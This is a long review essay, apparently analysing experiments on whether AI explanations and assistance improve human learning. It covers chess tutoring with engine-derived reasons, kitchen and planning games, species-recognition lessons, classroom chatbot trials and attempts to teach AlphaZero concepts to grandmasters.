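Two of the comparisons tested a confidence figure, which Schemmer and colleagues counted as an explanation. Both results were close to zero, so removing them would change little. More importantly, this choice means the 0.07 leaves out the large experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where everyone who had AI help saw the AI's confidence and further explanations brought no significant benefit.

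Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the meta-analysis with three times as many papers and 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16), which is statistically significant but very small. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this is about one more correct answer in 100. A randomly chosen person with explanations would beat a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time.

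Even this may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for weaknesses such as poor randomisation or dropping participants after the experiment. The benefit was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 (not significant) in those with the lowest. When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.06). He found no significant difference between explanations that highlighted inputs, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the AI's answer. His review mostly didn't cover written reasons from language models, so it can't show whether the link in the 2026 update is real.

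The small average could also combine opposite effects, as it did in several of the individual experiments. Schemmer and colleagues noticed that explanations made people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, in some of the papers they reviewed. Only the paper about meals reported that an explanation helped people recognise wrong advice. If explanations mostly raise acceptance, their benefit should depend on how accurate the AI is. Haag couldn't test this because most studies didn't report the necessary figures or were too similar to one another.

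### Learning and much stronger systems

These averages don't show whether people learned anything. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

The two reviews of explanations, by Schemmer and colleagues and by Haag, excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of help, because what they learned from one could affect their results with the next. Haag also excluded 19 papers in which people saw no explanation during the task. Some of these provided explanations afterwards to help people with later cases. These exclusions were reasonable for measuring assisted performance, but they removed evidence about unassisted performance. That evidence has to come from trials that test people later without the AI.

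The averages are also of little use for judging systems that are far better than any human. The 2024 review counted an AI as stronger if it outperformed the participants in that experiment, and 164 of the 370 effect sizes came from crowd workers. An AI that spots 73% of fake reviews when people spot 55% is in the same category as one that no expert could match. The gap between a beginner and a chess engine is much larger, and the averages can't show whether explanations become more useful or only harder to follow as the gap grows.

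## Experiments that teach chess to beginners

Two small experiments tested whether explanations improve people's unassisted performance at chess. Both compared people who got only a recommended move with people who also got a reason for it.

### Turning an engine's score into a sentence

Das and Chernova wanted the reasons to come from the engine itself. Their Rationale-Generating Algorithm works with any program that scores an option by adding up weighted factors. They used Stockfish, whose scoring formula had more than 100 factors, including the number of legal moves a side has, danger to the king, undefended enemy pieces, and pawns that can safely advance to the far end of the board.

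The algorithm works like this:

1. Stockfish recommends a move, and the algorithm splits the score of that move into its factors.
2. It puts the factors on a common scale.
3. It ranks them by size and keeps the top few.
4. It fits each one into a ready-made sentence, with one wording for factors that help the player and another for factors that hurt.
5. If the player proposes a move that ranks in the bottom third of all legal moves, it produces a warning in the same way.

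The second step is necessary because some factors have larger numbers than others in every position. Das and Chernova generated 120 random positions, with 2 to 32 pieces on the board, and recorded each factor's mean and standard deviation. The algorithm then converts a raw value *x* to

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose that after the recommended move, the legal-moves factor is 100 and the passed-pawn factor is 90. If the legal-moves factor has a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 25, its *z* is 0.2. If the passed-pawn factor has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 40, its *z* is 1.5. The algorithm would put the passed-pawn factor first, with a sentence such as "This move is good because your pawn can safely advance."

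This ranking picks out what is unusual about a position compared with random ones, which may not be why the move is better than the alternatives. For example, if the pawn could already advance safely, its factor will be high after almost any move. The warnings also miss some mistakes. In the king-and-pawn endgame described earlier, five of White's six legal moves give up the win, but only the bottom two would trigger a warning.

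A second version, RGA+, adds three facts that Stockfish's formula doesn't explicitly include: whether the move captures a piece, whether it gives check, and whether it leads to checkmate immediately or soon afterwards. Das and Chernova gave these facts more weight than the factors in the formula.

### Sixty players over three days

Das and Chernova recruited 68 people online who knew the rules of chess. They dropped eight who missed a day or won every game, and randomly assigned people to four conditions. The first group practised without guidance. The second saw the engine's best move highlighted on the board. The third saw the highlighted move with reasons from the engine's formula, and the fourth saw it with reasons from RGA+.

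Participants played nine endgames a day for three days. Each day, they played the first three and last three without help, as tests, and the middle three with whatever help their group received. Best play could win each endgame in at most four moves, and participants had ten moves to beat Stockfish, which always defended perfectly. The groups with help saw about 18 recommendations a day.

The tests meet several of the conditions Trattner set out. The boards were always new, the help was off, and the first three games on each of the second and third days came a day after the previous lesson.

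A win counted as 1, and a draw or running out of moves counted as a half. Das and Chernova calculated each move's percentile from its rank *k* among the *N* legal moves, counting up from the worst:

$$\text{percentile} = \frac{100(k-1)}{N-1}$$

These are all the comparisons between the groups:

| Comparison | Games won | Rank of moves |
|---|---|---|
| RGA+ against no guidance | RGA+ better | RGA+ better |
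| RGA+ against highlighted move | RGA+ better | No significant difference |
| RGA+ against engine's reasons | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Engine's reasons against no guidance | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Engine's reasons against highlighted move | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Highlighted move against no guidance | No significant difference | No significant difference |

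The groups did not differ significantly on the first day, when half of the test games came before any lesson. The differences grew over the next two days, and the RGA+ group improved most.

The second row of the table tests explanations most directly, because both groups saw the best move but only one group saw reasons. The result is mixed, perhaps because the two measures reward different things. In the king-and-pawn endgame, the second-best of six moves gets a percentile of 80, although it lets Black draw. Someone who learns to find the one or two moves that decide a game can win more often without much change in the average percentile of her moves. Chance could also explain the difference between the two measures.

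The many comparisons that found no significant difference are only weak evidence that those kinds of help don't work. If each group had 15 people and each person contributed one score, two groups would have to differ by almost a full standard deviation for the difference to be significant on the test Das and Chernova used. The experiment would miss a real benefit of half a standard deviation about nine times out of ten.

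### Whose reasons did the teaching?

In Das and Chernova's experiment, the group that saw only the engine's reasons did not do significantly better than people who practised alone. The reasons that helped included facts that the researchers had added. These results don't support Das and Chernova's conclusion, as it stands, that reasons generated automatically from an AI's internal model can teach people to do a task better.

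The experiment also doesn't show that the added facts caused the improvement. RGA+ worked better than practice without guidance and the engine's reasons did not, but the two kinds of reasons did not differ significantly. Das and Chernova suspect that a longer experiment would have separated them. Adding a fifth group that saw only the captures, checks and checkmates would have helped more than a longer experiment, because it would have shown whether the engine's factors contributed anything.

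The formula may also not explain why the engine chose a move, because the engine searches ahead as well. In an endgame that White can win within four moves, Stockfish can search to the end of the game. It recommends the move because it has found a forced win, so a sentence about the number of legal moves would be true but irrelevant. The sentence about checkmate, which Das and Chernova count as human knowledge, is probably closer to the reason for the engine's choice.

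Beginners may also need help with checkmate most. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studied a program that decides when to help a chess player. Its interventions were strongly associated with a vulnerable enemy king for weaker players, but not for stronger ones. The paper suggests that weaker players may need help finishing an attack, while stronger players already know how to give checkmate.

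The algorithm would be harder to use on many newer engines because it needs a list of named factors with weights. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) points out that neural-network engines learn their evaluation functions instead of using ones written by people. Das and Chernova acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to every kind of machine learning. Researchers have since used language models to put an engine's choices into words.

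### Forks, pins and empty reasons

Adding an explanation to a recommended move may make the learner look at the move for longer or take the system more seriously, whatever the explanation says. A placebic explanation, which is uninformative, helps to separate these effects from those of the content, much as a sugar pill does in a drug trial. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

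Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used such explanations in an online chess lesson on two tactics, forks and pins. In a fork, one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once. In a pin, an attacked piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Everyone first read a page with examples of both, then tried up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles. Each puzzle had one correct sequence, with two moves by the participant and one reply by the computer.

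After a wrong move in practice, all three groups saw the recommended move. One group saw only the move, another also saw a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and the third also saw an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all of the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests what beginners can learn from a good explanation, but not whether a machine can produce one.

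They scored each solved puzzle by speed and number of moves together:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

| Group | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Move and placebic explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Move and informative explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

A perfect two-move solution scores 0.129 if it takes 30 seconds, 0.110 if it takes 41 and 0.102 if it takes 48. But someone who makes one wrong move and finishes in 20 seconds also scores 0.129, so the averages don't show whether the informative explanations made people more accurate or only faster.

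In the test, people who had seen informative explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen placebic ones (*p* = 0.024). They did not score significantly higher than people who had seen only the moves, although Shymanski and colleagues say the result was close. These results show that the content of an explanation matters, but it remains uncertain whether adding an explanation to the moves helps at all.

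During practice, the placebic group did significantly better than the group that saw only moves. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty sentences gave people confidence in the system and in themselves. The advantage disappeared in the test, where the placebic group had the lowest average, so measuring only the practice puzzles would have made the empty sentences seem to work.

The test scores also leave out a lot of data. Shymanski and colleagues removed attempts that people didn't finish, that took more than five minutes or that included more than ten mistakes. This took out 3% of the practice attempts but 44% of the test attempts, leaving 208 of 371. It also removed some people entirely:

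| Group | People who took the test | People left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | 29 | 20 |
| Placebic explanation | 31 | 25 |
| Informative explanation | 37 | 25 |

The filter was meant to exclude people who gave up or clicked through moves at random, a real problem with paid online workers. But someone who learned nothing from the lesson might do the same. The filter removed a third of the informative group and a fifth of the placebic group, so the people who remained may no longer be comparable. It could also hide a benefit. If an explanation helped someone slowly solve a puzzle she would otherwise have abandoned, it would add a low score to her group's average.

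The remaining 70 people each contributed results from about three test puzzles. If the analysis treated these 208 results as independent, the *p*-value is too small, because a person who is quick at one puzzle is likely to be quick at the next.

### The same questions with other tasks

Both teams later ran similar experiments outside chess. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) avoided some of the earlier problems by using a larger sample and a task that few people knew. The researchers asked 189 Americans at what age people in made-up cases should start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. All three groups saw the best answer after each of ten practice cases. The informative explanations added reasons such as a long life expectancy, which makes it worth waiting for higher monthly payments.

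In ten further cases without explanations, the informative group was off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group that saw only answers. The informative group's lead over the placebic group was again significant (*p* = 0.0025). Its lead over the answers-only group, about four months, was not (*p* = 0.07), but it became significant when the researchers compared the bonuses people earned (*p* = 0.04). The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so it was zero for all errors of four years or more, however large.

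In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), Das, Kim and Chernova had 105 people run a kitchen in a computer game. The system recommended steps such as "Chop the tomato", and for some players it also named the dish the tomato was for. Others saw a longer explanation listing what the step made possible, and others got no help. In half of the groups that got help, about 15% of the recommendations were deliberately poor.

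Everyone then played one game alone. Meals were delayed least for the players who had seen which dish each step was for. But the only significant differences Das and colleagues report for this game are with players who had received bare recommendations from the faulty system. With 15 people in each of seven groups, the experiment was unlikely to detect smaller differences. It therefore doesn't show whether the explanations taught more than playing without help, or more than bare recommendations from a system that was always right.

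### Satisfied learners

Shymanski and colleagues asked people in the chess lesson to rate their satisfaction with the practice section and with the AI assistant, and how much its explanations had helped. None of the ratings differed significantly between groups, so asking users whether they liked the explanations, as developers often do to judge them, would not have distinguished the groups. On average, people rated informative explanations no higher than placebic ones for how much they explained. The researchers had expected any explanation to please people more than none, but the ratings didn't show this either.

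Finding no difference in a small experiment doesn't prove that people were equally satisfied. The pension experiment directly tested whether the two groups' satisfaction with the assistant differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The difference was within that limit (*p* = 0.048), although one group had learned noticeably more. The same test was inconclusive for satisfaction with the practice section and for how much people thought the explanations had helped.

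People who said that the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors in the test (the correlation between rating and error was −0.39). But they answered the survey after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus for every choice, so their ratings may have reflected how well they had just done.

Das and Chernova asked players each day whether their performance had improved, and the answers only partly matched the results. People who saw RGA+ reasons were more positive than those who practised alone or saw only highlighted moves, and they ended up winning more games than both groups. But they were already more positive on the first day, when the groups' results did not differ. On the second and third days, they were also more positive than people who saw only the engine's reasons, but did not play significantly better.

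The paper is inconsistent about whether the engine's reasons made people feel better about their progress than practising alone did. According to the text, they did not, but the table shows significant differences on the first two days. If the table is right, the engine's reasons made people feel that they were improving, even though the reasons had no measurable effect on their play.

Coached Othello players had a similar illusion when they rated their later unaided games. School pupils did too in a mathematics experiment described in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Those who practised with an unrestricted chatbot felt they had learned as much as their classmates, but did worse in the exam.

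### Short lessons and simple positions

Both chess experiments tested people without help, but Das and Chernova followed people for only three days, and Shymanski and colleagues tested their participants in the same sitting. Neither experiment shows whether anyone still looked for forks or checkmates a month later.

The 12-week experiment by Poulidis and colleagues lasted much longer, but its students had already trained at chess clubs for at least a year, and it had no group without explanations. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, whenever a student in either group missed the best move after an alert, the program showed that move and explained why it mattered. Glessmer (2026) adds in a summary of the study, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, that students in both groups learned more than students who had not used the platform. This result is encouraging for explained feedback,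 but the students who joined may have been keener than those who didn't, and the platform also gave them extra practice.

The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. Das and Chernova showed players the move and the reason before they had chosen, so they could play the move without thinking. Shymanski and colleagues waited to explain until the player had made a mistake. In the 12-week experiment, students who could reveal the best move in advance learned less than those who had to try first. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the harm came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within the student's reach. Asking about very easy or very hard ones made little difference.

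Records of ordinary online play fit this pattern. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on a chess site where anyone can have Stockfish analyse a finished game. Players did better later if they had looked at analysis of their failures, and worse if they had looked at analysis of their successes. They mostly chose to look at their successes. Because players chose what to analyse, other differences between them could explain part of the difference in later performance. According to a later version of the study, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), the site doesn't record who requested an analysis, so the researchers had to infer it from games against computer opponents.

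Classroom trials change many things at once. In *Enfoque Odychess* (2025), students taught with a method built around generative AI learned more about chess than a comparison group. But the method also used specially designed exercises, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of explanations.

The engine's superiority hardly mattered in either beginner experiment, because the positions were simple enough that a club player could have found nearly all the same moves and written the same explanations. An explanation such as "This forks the king and rook" works well because a beginner can check it by looking at the board, but stronger play often depends on a longer plan. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that an engine's evaluation often has little practical value to human players because they would have to find a precise series of good moves to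 use it.

For harder material, researchers have mostly used other designs. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) puts engine strategies into words and measures how well a player can follow them, not what the player has learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tried to teach ideas from a superhuman chess program to grandmasters.

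## Teaching experiments outside board games

The chess lessons each had a few dozen participants. Researchers have run larger teaching experiments in other settings, some with more than a thousand people, and in several they tested people a day, a week or more than a month after the teaching. But few of these experiments tested, as Das and Chernova's did, whether people learn more when they are given a reason than when they are given only the answer.

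### One tip for running a kitchen

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find the one sentence of advice that would help beginners most. Players managed a virtual kitchen and had to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger goes through chopping, cooking and plating in that order, and the three workers need different numbers of steps for each job:

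| | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Some players ran the full kitchen for three rounds. Others ran it for two, then lost the chef and played four more rounds with the remaining workers. The best possible time is 20 steps with the chef and 34 without.

To find a tip, the researchers first recorded people playing without advice. They then trained a neural network to run the kitchen by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. With its help they estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing well from then on. Every time step costs one point, so a higher *Q* means a faster finish. They tried each candidate tip on the recorded games and chose the one with the highest value of

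$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t} Q(s_{i,t},\, a'_{i,t})$$

where *k* is the number of games and *a′* is what the player would have done at that moment if she had followed the tip. If the tip didn't apply, *a′* is what she actually did. This favours advice about mistakes that people really make and that cost them a lot of time. The researchers used the games of the weakest quarter of players and discarded tips that rarely applied or often contradicted the network.

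For the kitchen without a chef, the winning tip was "Server should cook twice". If the sous-chef cooked all four burgers, the cooking alone would take 32 of the 34 steps, so it helps to have the server cook some of them, even though the server is the slowest cook.

New players then saw this tip, no tip, or one of two others. Earlier players had voted for "Server should cook once". A simpler program, which looked for things the best strategy does often without asking how much they matter, produced "Sous-chef should plate twice". Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* gives the average times after the chef had left:

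| Tip | First round without the chef | Last round | Perfect last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.73 | 37.82 | under 1% |
| Server should cook twice | 38.19 | 37.14 | 19% |
| Server should cook once | 38.26 | 37.62 | under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.74 | 38.37 | under 1% |

In the last round, players with the algorithm's tip were significantly faster than each of the other groups, but the average gain was modest. Players without a tip finished 3.8 steps behind the best possible time, and the tip removed less than a fifth of that gap. The paper reports that players without a tip needed four rounds to match the first-round speed of players with the algorithm's tip. By these averages, they had reached that speed by the third round.

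The last row shows that true advice can be unhelpful. The sous-chef does plate two burgers in the best strategy, but players who saw this tip did worse than players who saw none. Plating comes at the end, when it is too late to save much time, and the tip leaves out the cooking, which causes most of the delay.

The study excluded about half of the people who started the version without the chef (954 of 1,965) because they took more than 45 steps in a round, failed an attention check or broke another rule. If a confusing tip made more players go over the step limit, excluding them would make that group's average look better than it should.

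The experiment also measured assisted performance, since the tip stayed on the screen in every round without the chef. Players may have learned more than the tip contained, because those who saw the algorithm's tip increasingly followed other parts of the best strategy too, such as having the server chop only one burger, which no group had seen as a tip. But the experiment didn't test players afterwards without the tip, or in a different kitchen.

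None of the tips came with a reason, so the experiment doesn't compare explanations with advice alone. A reason might have helped, because many players didn't believe the algorithm's tip. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, quotes a player who "ignored the tip at first" and later found it useful. The share of players who followed the algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds.

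Persuading people to follow the tip sooner did little to improve their results. In a second experiment with 1,496 people, Bastani and colleagues paid some players to follow it in the first two rounds without the chef. By the last round, when the payments had stopped, these players were following the tip 18% more than players who had only seen it, but they finished just 0.4 steps faster. Telling players that top performers had followed the tip also made them follow it more, but didn't make them faster. To benefit from the tip, players had to rearrange the rest of their work around it.

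### Teaching people where to look first

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, switched off the help before testing people. They wanted to teach a way of planning, which is hard to correct because nobody can see what another person is thinking about, so they built a game that makes planning visible. The player moves a spider through a web in three steps and gains or loses money at each stop. The amounts are hidden, but before setting off the player can pay $1 to reveal any one of them.

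The first stop pays or costs at most $4, the second at most $8 and the third at most $48. The difference between the best and worst outcomes is therefore $8 at the first stop and $96 at the last.

The researchers treated each click as a decision with a cost and calculated the best clicking strategy by working backwards from every possible end of the process. The result was a simple strategy in which the player looks at the final stops first and, as soon as she finds $48, goes there without looking further.

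The same calculation shows how bad any other click is. If *b* is what the player knows so far and *c* is her click, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(b,c) = \max_{c'} Q(b,c') - Q(b,c)$$

where *Q* is now the expected value of making that click and planning perfectly afterwards. After a poor click, the tutor made her wait, longer for a larger loss, and highlighted the places she should have looked at instead.

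A second group got feedback on their moves, such as "You should have moved left", with waiting times worked out in a similar way. A third group practised without feedback. After ten practice problems, everyone solved a new set alone. On the scale below, 0 is what a player would get by choosing paths at random and 100 is about the best possible score:

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
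|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer game with a different story | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Longer game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The feedback in the second column, which gave people the right move for one web, is the closest thing in this experiment to a bare answer. On the first three tests, people who got it did no better than people who had practised without any feedback. Feedback on planning applied to every web, and it also helped in a longer game about routing aeroplanes. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because people got planning feedback on every click but move feedback only on their first move. The tutor showed people where they should have looked, but neither kind of feedback gave reasons.

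The road trip was a harder test of whether people could use the idea elsewhere. They had to plan a cheap trip ending in a city with an airport, using a slow search engine to look up hotel prices. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so it again made sense to check the end of the trip first. People who had trained with the tutor did so on 46% of the trips, although nearly all of them had done so in the game. They scored 8 points higher than people who had practised without feedback, but not significantly higher than people who had got feedback on their moves. Even these results may overstate how well the game's lesson would carry over to ordinary life, because the researchers had just asked everyone how it might help in planning a road trip.

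Another experiment in the series separated the tutor's messages from its waiting times:

| Feedback in practice | Score without feedback |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8 |
| Messages only | 71.8 |
| Waiting times only | 77.7 |
| Both | 87.5 |

Only the group that got both messages and waiting times did significantly better than the group that got neither. The published intervals imply that adding messages to the waiting times improved performance by between about 0 and 20 points. Callaway and colleagues conclude that the penalty was especially important, but the waiting may have helped partly by giving people time to take in the message. Each message stayed on the screen for as long as the wait lasted, while people who got messages without penalties saw each one for only a second.

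The tutor taught people a habit more than an understanding of when to use it. In a follow-up, they kept looking at the final stops first in a game where this was not especially useful. Bastani and colleagues found something similar when they asked people who had only run the full kitchen what they would advise if the chef left. The most common answer was that the server shouldn't cook, which is right only when there is a chef. Explaining the reason for a rule could help, because someone who knows why it works can notice when it no longer applies. Callaway and colleagues suggest adding such explanations in future versions.

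The tutor also had a fairly easy idea to teach. People who practised without feedback already looked at a final stop first in 66% of the test problems. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) points out that people plan almost as well as they can in some situations and consistently badly in others. A tutor of this kind can help only in situations where people plan badly.

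### Classifiers as teachers

People can also learn from programs that sort pictures or texts into categories. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught people to tell similar species apart. In most automated lessons of this kind, the learner sees a picture, guesses the name, and is told the right one. Mac Aodha and colleagues also highlighted the part of the picture that identifies the species, such as the white spots on a Queen butterfly's wings.

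Their method needs no expert to mark the pictures. A neural network learns to recognise the species from labelled photographs, and the program then calculates how much each part of a picture contributed to the correct label. This gives every point a value *e* between 0 and 1. To judge how hard a highlight is to read, the program averages

$$-e \log e$$

over all the points. The result is 0 for a point that is either fully lit or dark, and about 0.35 for one that is half lit. A small bright patch therefore scores as easy, and a faint glow over the whole butterfly as hard.

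The program uses these scores to choose which pictures to show. In its model, a learner follows one rule as long as the rule gives the right names, and switches to another when it fails. The program picks the pictures that should do most to steer the learner away from bad rules, and favors those that have clear highlights and look typical of their species. An earlier program tended to choose unusual specimens, which make poor examples.

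People taught this way did better on test pictures, on average, than people taught by existing methods. This experiment comes closer than the kitchen or planning experiments to comparing explanations with answers alone, because the existing methods gave learners only the names. But the new method also chose different pictures, so its advantage may not come entirely from the highlights. The network also supplied only the explanations, since the correct names came from the people who had labelled the photographs.

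For text, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) set out to use a model to build tutorials for people. Such tutorials have to explain why a word like "Chicago" is a sign of a fake hotel review. A learner who knows only the word can't do much with a review of a hotel in Boston. If she also knows that invented reviews tend to be vague about location, she can look for the same vagueness there.

### Chatbots in class and at work

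A chatbot can explain almost anything in a school textbook, but it can also do the homework. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested both possibilities with nearly a thousand high-school students in mathematics classes. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions, and a third group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives the results compared with the group that had no AI:

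| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Suppose a class would score 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam without AI. With the plain chatbot, it would score 59 in practice and 33 in the exam. With hints, it would score 91 in practice and about 40 in the exam. The hints prevented the drop in exam scores, but scoring 51 points higher in practice led to no detectable benefit in the exam a little later.

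*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working-paper version of the study, suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". That fits the results, but the experiment did not compare explanations with answers alone, because students could ask the plain chatbot for either.

The same can happen to adults at work. In a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, software engineers learned an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). According to Fan, those who had an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish their tasks significantly faster. The difference in scores was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen engineer who worked without AI would outscore one who worked with it about 70% of the time.

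Shen and Tamkin also reviewed screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Engineers who engaged with the material while using it tended to keep their quiz scores up, and those who handed over the work tended to do badly. But the engineers chose how to use it. Suppose half would have scored 80 on the quiz anyway and like to ask questions, while the other half would have scored 60 and prefer to hand over the work. The first half would then score 20 points higher even if asking questions taught them nothing.

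Other trials in Fan's review point in different directions:

- Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 people an AI assistant and then tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain was still there a week later.
- Liu and colleagues (2026) ran trials with 1,222 people in all. AI help improved their immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations.
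- Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

Contractor and Reyes and Liu and colleagues reached different conclusions about whether AI helps, but both teams found that the effect depended on how people used it. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when it was taken away. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm fell mainly on people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Shen and Tamkin found the same pattern. Chance is a less likely explanation for a result found in three studies, but people chose how to use the AI in all of them, so the pattern could also arise because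 keener learners ask for explanations.

One way around this problem is to vary how tempting the AI is. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did this with logic puzzles by randomly making AI help cheap or expensive. People first solved puzzles alone, then could pay for help, and then solved more alone. They asked for more help when it was cheap. From the first set of puzzles to the last, the average reward people earned rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is what one would expect if relying on help slows learning, but the evidence is weak. A difference at least as large as the one between cheap help and no AI, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in five.

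The test itself also has to exclude AI, which is no longer easy. Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform before and after the release of ChatGPT (June 2026; titled "Faster Completion, Less Learning" according to FutureEd's *From the Field*). After the release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems a chatbot can solve. Their later results got worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones, so the unsupervised tests alone would have suggested that students were learning more. Other things changed in those years too, so the drop in supervised results may not all be due to AI.

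### Why some lessons lasted

A rule has to be simple enough for people to remember and use. In pilot studies of the kitchen game, players couldn't cope with combinations of tips, even when the best strategy included them. People who had learned the one-sentence rule "Look at the final stops first" from the planning tutor followed it in 98% of the test problems.

Callaway and colleagues also tried a version of the spider game in which all three stops had the same range of rewards. The best strategy has no short description, because it involves following up promising paths, preferring places that several paths share, and applying a complicated rule for when to stop. People who trained on this version used a strategy close to the best one only 17% of the time. But the tutor still raised their scores by 18 points over practice alone, about as much as in the simpler game, so they evidently learned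 something useful without learning the whole strategy.

Effort during practice also seems to matter. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. Fan draws on this idea to argue that people learn partly by recalling, checking and correcting, so an assistant that does these things for them takes away some of the learning. In a trial with 968 people by Kumar and colleagues (2026), learners practised responding to others with empathy themselves, while the AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

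Leaving learners to do everything themselves can also go wrong. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. The odds of students revising their work were about three times higher when the feedback told them what to change than when it only asked them to reflect. The revisions show that students acted on the feedback, but not whether they will write better next time, although Fan counts the result as evidence about lasting ability.

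The results may differ because some learners could see the answer before trying the problem, while others saw it only afterward. The planning tutor showed people the right place to look, and the species lessons gave the right name, only after the learner had made a choice. A student with a plain chatbot can get the solution before thinking about the problem. This explanation also fits the 12-week chess experiment, in which being able to reveal the best move in advance held students back. However, none of the experiments outside chess changed only the timing. The mathematics trial, for example, also changed what the chatbot gave students.

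A rule about what the AI may show can't guarantee effort either. Fan distinguishes the kind of help an experimenter provides from the thinking the learner does. Someone can click through hints without reading them, or get a full solution and check it line by line. Experimenters can assign the help at random, but so far they have only observed the thinking.

Fan proposes randomly assigning people to receive answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of their own attempt, recording how they use this help, and testing them later on new problems without AI. To measure what explanations contribute, such an experiment would also need a group that gets the same answers at the same time as the answers-only group, but with explanations.

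## Teaching grandmasters concepts extracted from AlphaZero

A knowledgeable person could have given most of the lessons in these experiments. But a program that beats every human might rely on ideas that no human teacher has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas inside a chess program and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

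AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves look promising. A search then uses those estimates to explore lines of play and choose a move.

### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues write *M* for what machines know and *H* for what humans know. Most research on explaining AI deals with the overlap between the two, but they were interested in *M* − *H*, the knowledge that only machines have. Their best-known example comes from Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised both the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with move 37 of their second game.

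Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge.

Much of what AlphaZero's network represents is familiar to human players. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* tested whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could predict human chess concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. This worked for many concepts. But as AlphaZero became stronger, the predictions of Stockfish's measure of threats first improved and then got worse.

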